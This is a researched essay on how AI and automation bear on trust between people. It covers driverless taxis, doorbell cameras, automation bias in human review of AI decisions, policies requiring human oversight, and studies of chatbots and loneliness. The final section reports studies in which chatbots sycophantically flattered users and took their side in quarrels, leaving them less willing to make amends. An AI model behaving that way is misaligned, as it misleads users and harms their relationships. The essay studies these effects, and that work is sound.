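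People who trust strangers start conversations with them somewhat more often. Among Americans who trust a stranger who strikes up a conversation, 70% start such conversations themselves at least monthly, compared with 51% of those who don't. Only about a third of Americans have this trust, so around six in ten of those who start conversations with strangers at least monthly don't trust strangers who do the same to them (0.66 × 51% is about 34% of Americans, out of the 57% who start them that often). They may be relying on something like Goffman's civil inattention, which lets either person end the exchange.

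Silver and colleagues found a similar pattern in a March 2025 survey. People who said that most people can be trusted were somewhat more inclined to open the door to strangers and a little more likely to make small talk in public. The difference was much larger for giving a neighbour a set of keys. Trust seems to matter most where people have something to lose, as Mayer's definition implies, and small talk carries little risk.

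Experiments suggest that people avoid talking to strangers partly because they underestimate how pleasant it will be. In research published in 2014, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder randomly assigned commuters on Chicago trains and buses to talk to a stranger, sit alone or do whatever they normally did. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters had predicted the opposite, partly because they underestimated how willing strangers were to talk. People who avoid a conversation because they expect it to be dull don't find out whether they were wrong.

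Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn studied an encounter that machines can replace more directly. They asked some customers in a coffee shop to chat with the person serving them and others to be as efficient as possible. Customers who chatted left in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Like Epley and Schroeder, they mainly measured how people felt, not whether people thought strangers were honest, and a pleasant chat is evidence that a stranger is good company but doesn't show that he is honest.

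Chance meetings occasionally lead to friendship. Hampton and colleagues cite interviews in a range of public places in which one person in six had met someone there who became a long-term friend. People who avoid strangers to save a few minutes notice the time they save, but they can't know whether they might have made a friend.

### The driverless taxi

Taxi passengers have more at stake than small talk, because they are alone with the driver and can't easily leave. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and some women have told reporters that they prefer no driver to one they don't know. But a passenger may choose a driverless car because she fears unfamiliar drivers, because she thinks the machine drives better, or because she likes the quiet, so her choice isn't clear evidence that she has replaced trust in a person with trust in a machine.

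Lifts went through a similar change. Early passengers told an attendant which floor they wanted, and he closed the doors, steered, stopped the cage level with the floor and warned them to watch their step. Hirschauer recounts how engineers automated these jobs one after another. They also had to persuade people that the machinery was safe. Elisha Otis demonstrated his automatic emergency brake by riding in the lift in public, and then invited members of the audience to join him. But the attendant had also protected passengers simply by being there, and nobody automated that. Without him, passengers faced a risk of crime from each other, which they could fear even if they trusted the brake completely.

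Unlike people in a lift, passengers in a driverless taxi usually ride alone or with people they know. This removes the risk from other passengers, but people outside the car can still cause trouble. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a car run by Waymo, the largest American operator, and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still while they stood in its way. A human driver might have threatened to call the police or reversed away, though a driver might also ask a passenger for her number.

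A passenger's fear of a taxi driver may also depend on whether she sees him mainly as a businessperson selling her a service or as a stranger who might start a conversation. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 67% of Americans trusted businesspeople they buy goods or services from, about twice as many as trusted a stranger who starts a conversation. Among people born before 1960, 83% trusted the businesspeople they buy from, compared with 51% of those born in the 2000s. This lower trust may make young people more willing to ride without a driver, though familiarity with the technology could also explain their willingness, as it could with chatbots.

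Ride-hailing apps had already changed the encounter by showing passengers the driver's name, photograph and rating before the car arrives. This gives passengers some assurance, but they may still need generalized trust. In *Generalized trust as a foundation for online trust*, Hadler, Vrečar and Schaffer (2025) asked 1,434 Austrian internet users how far they trusted people they had communicated with only online. Generalized trust was the strongest predictor of this online trust, but the correlation was only 0.22. The result may not apply to drivers, because passengers meet them in person.

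Trust in a driverless car is trust in how well it drives. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Someone who chooses a driverless car because of those figures has compared its skill with a human driver's without considering the human driver's character.

Trust in the company is a different matter, because the car has cameras inside and the company knows where the passenger got in and out. She may find the cameras intrusive, or she may feel safer because of them, in which case she might feel just as safe with a human driver and a camera.

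Suppose three passengers each assign a dollar value to each of their worries about a ride. The fares are equal, and each passenger chooses the car with the lower total.

| | Ana | Beth | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the driver might behave | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| How well the driver drives | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Car with a driver** | **8** | **6** | **8** |
| How well the machine drives | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| What the company might do with its recordings | 1 | 1 | 7 |
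| **Driverless car** | **6** | **3** | **9** |

Ana and Beth both choose the driverless car, but for different reasons, which a count of rides would not show. Ana thinks the machine drives worse than a person and chooses it only because she is afraid of the driver. Beth has little fear of drivers and thinks the machine drives better. Carla fears drivers more than Beth does and rates the machine just as highly, but she takes the car with a driver because she doesn't trust the company.

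Changing one feature at a time would show their reasons. If Ana could have a driver whose behaviour didn't worry her, the first row would fall to zero and she would choose him, while Beth would still choose the machine. If the company stopped recording, Carla would switch to the driverless car. A survey of people who already ride in driverless cars would leave out Carla, so it would probably overstate how much the public trusts the company.

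Only Ana's choice resembles the substitution hypothesis, and it fits only partly. She relies on the machine because she distrusts drivers, but that distrust hasn't made her think any better of the machine. She may also trust most strangers, but not a man who controls the doors of the car she is in.

Avoiding the driver could even lead a woman to spend more time among other strangers. Hampton and colleagues found that 12% of lone women on Chestnut Street were using a mobile phone, compared with 6% of lone men. They suggest that phones may make women feel less vulnerable when alone in public. Women also made up a larger share of the people at three of the four places than they had 30 years earlier, though Hampton and colleagues attribute this mainly to paid work. Similarly, a woman who knows she can get home without an unknown driver may stay longer at a party where she knows nobody, and meet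 several strangers there.

### Tills, maps and doorbells

Other machines replace encounters in which people have less to fear. They also change who can observe what people do.

| Machine | Encounter that disappears | Who can now watch |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | A ride with an unknown driver | The taxi company, through cameras in the car |
| Self-checkout | Paying a cashier | The shop, through cameras and scales, and an attendant |
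| Navigation app | Asking a passer-by the way | The app's maker, through the phone's location |
| Doorbell camera | Opening the door to find out who is there | The resident, the company that stores the video, and anyone they share it with |

The films and the Pew and Marquette findings don't compare people who use these machines with people who don't, so they can't show whether any of the four machines affects trust. They do help show where trust would be most likely to change.

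At a self-checkout, the shop watches the customer more closely than she watches it. Scales check that she has bagged what she scanned, and an attendant comes over if something is wrong. These checks give the shop assurance about her honesty, while she no longer deals with a cashier whose honesty she could judge. How much she loses by not dealing with a cashier depends on the shop. Jacobs describes a morning on which Bernie Jaffe, who ran a candy store near her home, helped children across the road, lent a customer a dollar, looked after two sets of keys, gave directions and listened to someone talk about troubles at home, none of which a till could do. But a cashier in a large supermarket, under orders to keep the queue moving, may never have done any of these things, so a customer who serves herself there may lose only a greeting.

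A navigation app replaces asking for directions, a smaller encounter but one in which a stranger does a favour for nothing in return. Someone who asks the way learns whether a passer-by will stop and help, which is closer to what the standard trust question measures than anything she could learn from a cashier, who is paid to be polite. But she would rarely have asked more than a few times a year, and with the app she may walk through districts she once avoided for fear of getting lost, in which case she will pass more strangers while speaking to fewer of them.

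Doorbell cameras seem the most likely of the four to affect trust, because they change what people see of strangers as well as whether they meet them. Hardly anyone trusts an unknown caller to begin with, and a camera lets a resident look at the caller, and often speak to him, without opening the door or being at home. Civil inattention depends on two people noticing each other and then looking away, but the caller can't see who is watching him or tell when they have stopped. Jacobs's neighbours also watched the street, but they were there and could intervene, whereas someone who sees a fight on her phone from an office across town can only call the police.

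What the resident sees could make her more or less trusting. If she looks at every caller, she will mostly see people delivering parcels or looking for a different house, and may come to fear strangers less. If she looks only when the system or a neighbour warns her of someone suspicious, she will see an unrepresentative few and may become more afraid. A survey that found camera owners less trusting than other people wouldn't show which effect cameras have, because distrustful people may be more likely to buy them. Researchers could instead give cameras to a random half of the households that want one, and ask all the households the standard trust question before and a year after.

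## What trust in AI does to human oversight

Many organisations that use AI have a person check its work, such as a doctor who reads a scan after the machine has, or a programmer who reviews code an AI system wrote. Trust in AI can weaken this check. A reviewer who trusts the machine may look less closely. People affected by the decisions may also stop wanting her to make the final decision, if they prefer the machine because they distrust people like her.

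### How a better machine can let more errors through

Suppose a machine that assesses benefit claims errs in 5% of cases. A reviewer checks every case and catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of claimants get a wrong decision. The office then buys a better machine that errs in 2% of cases. The reviewer notices that it is nearly always right and starts checking only a quarter of cases. She still catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks, but that is only 20% of all the machine's errors. As a result, 1.6% of claimants get a wrong decision, 60% more than with the old machine.

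If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of cases the reviewer checks and d the share of errors that a check catches, the share of cases that end up wrong is e(1 − cd). With the new machine, the reviewer would have to check at least 62.5% of cases to do as well as before.

| | Machine errs | Cases checked | Errors caught when checked | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 5% | All | 80% | 1% |
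| New machine | 2% | A random quarter | 80% | 1.6% |
| New machine | 2% | All | 80% | 0.4% |
| New machine, subtler errors | 2% | All | 40% | 1.2% |
| New machine | 2% | A quarter that contains three-quarters of the errors | 80% | 0.8% |

The fourth row covers the case where the better machine now makes only subtle mistakes. The office then does slightly worse than before, even if the reviewer stays just as diligent. The last row shows how much the result depends on which cases she sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes this point about oversight in general, though its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers.

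People seem to check a machine's work less the more reliable it has been. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another began checking again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

In one study's main experiment, 36 people who knew Python each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. Although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

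Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience with AI agents did no better than others. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that rise.

A visible failure seems to have restored participants' attention only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, people reviewing a system that rarely fails visibly will seldom be alert.

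A clearer display may not improve oversight much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses artificial tasks. Someone who has to maintain code for years may read it more carefully than a study volunteer would.

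### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers first noticed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, in aviation. It can lead a pilot to miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or to follow a wrong instruction even though the other instruments contradict it. But people also follow bad advice from other people, so an experiment has to compare responses to human and machine advice to show that people defer to machines in particular.

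Before chatbots were in wide use, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people in the Netherlands were more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In their first experiment, 605 participants judged teachers' performance. They saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Only 11.5% of those given the algorithm's prediction followed it, compared with 11.9% of those given the expert's, so the experiment showed no sign of automation bias.

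A second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. In a third experiment, with 1,345 people, civil servants' odds of following the algorithm were about half their odds of following the expert. They may have been unusually wary because the Dutch tax authority had recently caused a scandal by using a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefits fraud.

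Dutch police officers were similarly selective. In the experiment described in *'Just like I thought'*, they trusted and followed a mock crime-prediction system's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Such officers would catch some of a system's errors but miss those that match their own prejudices.

Doctors may defer to an AI system even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very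 experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

Language models can argue for a diagnosis, which gives doctors more to be persuaded by. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

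Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than with none. Another study, with 223 health professionals, did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved unaided.

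References to sources can make wrong advice harder to resist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

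The researchers didn't assign these judgements at random, and a doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been more inclined to see support for the alternative. Still, these doctors read the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and it sometimes misled them.

Other trials have found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help and adopted an AI error in only 12, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so they adopted about one in ten of its errors. That is much better than the radiologists did, but the 0.2% figure reflects the AI's accuracy more than the pathologists' vigilance.

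*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. However, the trial did not feed them wrong advice, so it did not test whether they would notice it.

Warnings about specific cases can help people oversee AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about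 1 to 14 points. The average rating of three other language models determined the colour of the light. The doctors therefore oversaw one AI system better partly by trusting others, which would not help them catch an error that all the models shared.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments often respond to the risk of faulty AI by requiring a person to review its decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this review.

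Some of the policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having somebody sign off on each one. Others rely on officials to overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, but Green cites evidence that their overrides often make decisions worse. American judges have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Other policies call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Police in London were free to reject the matches from a live facial recognition system, but they judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

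Green also argues that these rules do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer reassures people about systems that should not be used at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to consult a score that must not change the sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply.

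When a decision turns out badly, the rules also shift the blame from the managers who bought the system and set the workload to the caseworker who approved the decision. In 2025, according to the Ford School at the University of Michigan, Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

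One reply is that poor oversight results from poor design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what reviewers need: they should know they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. Few of the reviewers in Green's examples had all of this. Green does cite an exception, in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But training alone is not enough, as the doctors in Pakistan showed.

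*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into several layers. In its example of an AI system that evaluates applicants, the person dealing with an applicant can ignore the AI's assessment and make her own. Others watch for problems across many applicants, such as speech-recognition errors that affect some groups more than others, and can switch the system off. This answers part of Green's objection, because nobody looking at a single case could see that pattern. The approach is also close to Green's own proposal, since most of the protection would come from the institution rather than the individual reviewer.

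Another defence of human oversight is that a claimant, like the prisoner seeking parole, may want a person to hear her case and answer for the result, however accurate the machine is. That is a good reason to require a hearing, but it doesn't support a rule that an official can satisfy by approving a decision in thirty seconds.

### Who may overrule the machine

A right to correct AI decisions gives whoever holds it power over other people, and it will last only if those people accept it. Suppose a woman welcomes AI in the benefits office because she believes the caseworkers favour their friends. She will see a rule that lets a caseworker overrule the AI as a way for the favouritism to return. She can object to the rule without thinking highly of the AI, as long as she thinks less of the caseworker.

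Which hypothesis about trust is right matters most for human oversight. People who trust AI because they trust the institutions that govern it should want those institutions to keep their power over it, while people who trust AI because they distrust those institutions should want them to lose it. The larger the second group's share of AI's supporters, the less support there will be for oversight.

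Her suspicion could also be justified. She has in mind overseers like the judges who overruled risk scores to the disadvantage of Black defendants, and the police officers who followed only the advice they agreed with. But if caseworkers couldn't override the machine, nobody could help the claimants it misjudges. An office could instead give her some assurance about the caseworkers, for example by making them record a reason for every change and having a second office look for patterns in the changes.

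There is little evidence that distrust of officials reduces support for human oversight of AI. Most participants in the experiment by Claudy and colleagues preferred an AI to an official biased against them, but they could not choose an AI checked by an official. When Quinnipiac offered Americans such a combination for medical scans, most chose it, and few people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make hiring or parole decisions unsupervised. Distrust of officials may be turning some people against oversight, but most Americans still support it.

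Support for replacing politicians can look much higher. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of seats in their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 54% of Germans, 56% of the Dutch and 69% of Britons were against. The question combines two proposals, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could have said yes without caring whether an AI got the seats.

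Distrust of politicians fits some of these differences but not others. Spaniards and Italians tend to trust their parliaments less than Germans and the Dutch do. But Britons don't think highly of politicians either, and they were the most opposed. In China, where surveys find very high trust in the government, 75% were in favour. These national totals also can't show whether the people who wanted to replace politicians were the ones who distrusted them.

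The effect of distrust on people's opinion of AI probably varies within a country too. Flanders and Nungsari sorted World Values Survey respondents into eleven groups by their values. They found that people's opinion of AI was linked to their views of institutions' legitimacy in only some of the groups.

### How much distrust is useful

Encouraging some distrust could counter the carelessness that too much trust may cause, and *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) argues for doing so. The aim is to avoid both overtrust, when people rely on an AI that is wrong, and disuse, when they ignore one that is right. More trust reduces disuse. To reduce overtrust, Peters and Visser say, people must not only be less willing to rely on the system but also recognise reasons not to. A programmer could therefore expect an agent's code to work in general and still look for the unusual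 input that breaks it.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, use "healthy distrust" in a broader sense. They imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using a system that predicts people's future illnesses and meets every official requirement. They argue that a customer would have good reason to distrust the system, even if it doesn't overestimate her risk, because the insurer would earn more if it did. Testing the system's accuracy would not address her concern. Her complaint may be with the insurer rather than the software, but she encounters the software only through the insurer's use of it.

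The example also shows that a person's trust can be perfectly calibrated to a machine's reliability and still serve somebody else's interests. Suppose each wrong decision in the benefits office costs the claimant 100, and each check costs the office 2. With the old machine, a check prevented an average loss of 4 (0.05 × 0.8 × 100), so it was worth making. With the new machine, a check prevents an average loss of only 1.6, so a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and gives equal weight to the office's costs and the claimant's, should stop checking. The total cost per case then falls from 3 to 2. But the office saves 2 per case while claimants' average loss doubles from 1 to 2, because the share of wrong decisions rises from 1% to 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the office spends any of its savings on claimants.

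People who distrust AI too much miss out on help it could have given them. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI working alone may soon provide better care in some areas than doctors who use AI (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*). They relied partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The analysis found that combining humans and AI improved results where humans did better than the AI, but adding a human made the AI's results worse where the AI did better.

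The benefits office shows how this can happen. Suppose its reviewer checks every case and still catches 80% of errors, but now also wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. With the old machine, she corrects 4% of all cases and introduces errors into 1.9%, so her review clearly helps. With the new one, she corrects 1.6% and introduces errors into just under 2%, so claimants would be better off without her review, even though she is as good at her job as before.

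The dermatology experiment supports the same conclusion. Counts reported by Chanda and colleagues show that the AI's answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had seen them. Doctors missed far more correct answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times, but 61 times they were wrong and did not adopt its right one. The AI may have scored higher because the questions were multiple-choice and came from existing question banks. A version using a model from the same family was right 62% of the time on open-ended questions about newly published cases.

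Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs an AI healthcare company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association, which has its own stake in the future of doctors, insists that humans must stay in the loop and cannot be replaced. Another physician, Ranji, urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing medicine's decades of experience trying to improve the quality of care.

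If doctors stop making diagnoses themselves, they will lose skill, and part of the argument for removing them will become true as a result. Emanuel and his co-authors note that endoscopists who worked with AI have already shown signs of losing skill. To keep its doctors able to catch AI's mistakes, a hospital would have to give them some cases to diagnose without AI and accept somewhat worse results on those cases.

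### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies have argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

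Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

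All three executives say publicly that people should stay in control, and all run or work for companies that gain when people delegate more to AI. Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a car but harder to apply to a benefits office, where a machine completes a series of small tasks that together determine who in a city gets help with the rent.

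## What using AI does to trust and ties between people

A decline in trust would do the most damage if it made people less willing to help each other. Silver and colleagues found in March 2025 that 82% of Americans who say most people can be trusted would bring in a neighbour's mail or water their plants, compared with 67% of less trusting people. Trusting people were also more willing to save water or electricity if officials asked them (78% compared with 64%), take a meal to a sick friend, or lend a friend money in an emergency. They were more likely to expect friends and neighbours to do the same for them.

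These answers describe what people say they would do. Trust was only modestly associated with going to community meetings or working with others on local problems.

The survey also doesn't show that trust makes people helpful. Losing a job or facing discrimination can lower a person's trust, and someone short of money has less to lend, however much she trusts her neighbours. Receiving help may also build trust, since a woman whose neighbour waters her plants every summer has a reason to think well of people. Trust and helpfulness may also both depend on where people live. More than two-thirds of people who saw their neighbours as similar to themselves trusted most or all of them, while most of those who saw their neighbours as very different trusted only some or none.

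Even if trust accounted for the whole 15-point gap, its decline would have had little effect on favours like these. The fall from 46% to 34% would have lowered the share of people willing to bring in the mail by about two points (0.12 × 15). The loss could grow if people who get no help stop helping others.

AI could weaken ties between people if they ask it questions or talk to it instead of each other. It could also make people harder to trust if nobody can tell whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote a message. Researchers have tested both ideas, but have nearly always measured outcomes such as loneliness or trust in a particular sender rather than generalized trust.

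### Taking AI away and adding more of it

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI displaces other people. Between May and July 2026, they blocked access to 36 AI services for 625 American ChatGPT users. A random half lost access for two weeks, and the control group lost it for one day. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics they discussed with it concerned relationships or personal reflection.

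Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those without AI than in the control group. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People without AI also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their working hours, mood and general well-being did not differ significantly from the control group's. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

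When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of people who had gone without AI described little or no change, and about as many described an improvement. About 8% said they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe. About 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which they might also have gained by giving up television.

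The participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who had may have looked for a benefit from their two-week sacrifice. More of the control group dropped out (26% against 14%), perhaps because they could earn a bonus of less than $6, compared with $80 for the group giving up AI, though adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results. The lasting effect is harder to explain. People who had given up AI said they were still using it less two weeks later, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference from the control group. They may have kept the habit of asking people.

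Trials that had people use AI more have mostly found smaller effects or none. The best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice. They were assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the time of year could have caused both changes.

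Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. But they chose how long to spend, and someone whose best friend moves away may become lonelier and also chat more. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. The randomised comparisons showed only small differences. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, and people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, though this difference disappeared with heavy use.

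*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term university students. Each day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot helped no more than the journal. It would do harm only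 if it replaced something better, such as texting a stranger.

The longest study concerns people who often use AI for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers can't tell which came first, because they measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't take part in that survey.

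None of these studies reports a result for generalized trust. They measured other things, mostly over a few weeks:

| Study | Comparison | Main outcomes | Followed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | Two weeks, then two more |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Loneliness, socialising, dependence on the chatbot | Four weeks |
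| Trial with word games | AI companion or word games | Loneliness, relationships | 21 days, then four weeks |
| UBC | Fellow student, chatbot or journal | Loneliness | Two weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter users of AI characters | Well-being, time with people | About a year |

Even if the trial by Zhao and colleagues had asked the standard trust question, the 500 people who finished it were too few to reliably detect anything but a large change. If a third of them were trusting, giving up AI would have had to change that share by about 12 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trust among Americans fell by about that much between 1972 and 2018. Asking the same people before and after would make smaller changes somewhat easier to detect.

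The results of the trials that added a chatbot and the one that took AI away may not conflict. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about five minutes a day with the chatbot, and many already used ChatGPT. The people who gave up AI lost its help with everyday tasks, but people can also get such help from each other.

### Questions that colleagues no longer hear

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports experiments in which people who used AI for work tasks were less inclined to ask colleagues for help afterwards. The paper also cites evidence that access to AI can make students seek less help from classmates or teachers. It describes a study by Zhai and Qu in which people who sought help from AI instead of a colleague felt more independent and less indebted, which led them to ask AI more in future.

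Owing someone a favour can be uncomfortable, but it also gives two people a reason to deal with each other again. An office worker who asks a chatbot about her spreadsheet owes nobody a favour, and her colleague doesn't learn that she values his advice, though he may prefer not to be interrupted. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not how often they asked a colleague over the following months. They also concern trust between people who know each other more than trust in strangers.

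Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that after ChatGPT's release, visits and new questions declined at Stack Overflow, a large website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline was greatest on topics that ChatGPT handles well. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no such decline, possibly because their members had closer social ties. The study measured activity on the sites, not trust, and its data ended in March 2023, four months after the release.

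A programmer who got an answer on Stack Overflow received a favour from a stranger. But strangers there could also be curt with beginners, so losing these encounters to AI might not lower anyone's opinion of people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots about their quarrels with each other. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

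In the researchers' first experiment, 804 people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. Those who read the flattering reply were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot, and flattery reduced their willingness by 10%. In both experiments, flattery made people surer they had been right. They also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers more highly.

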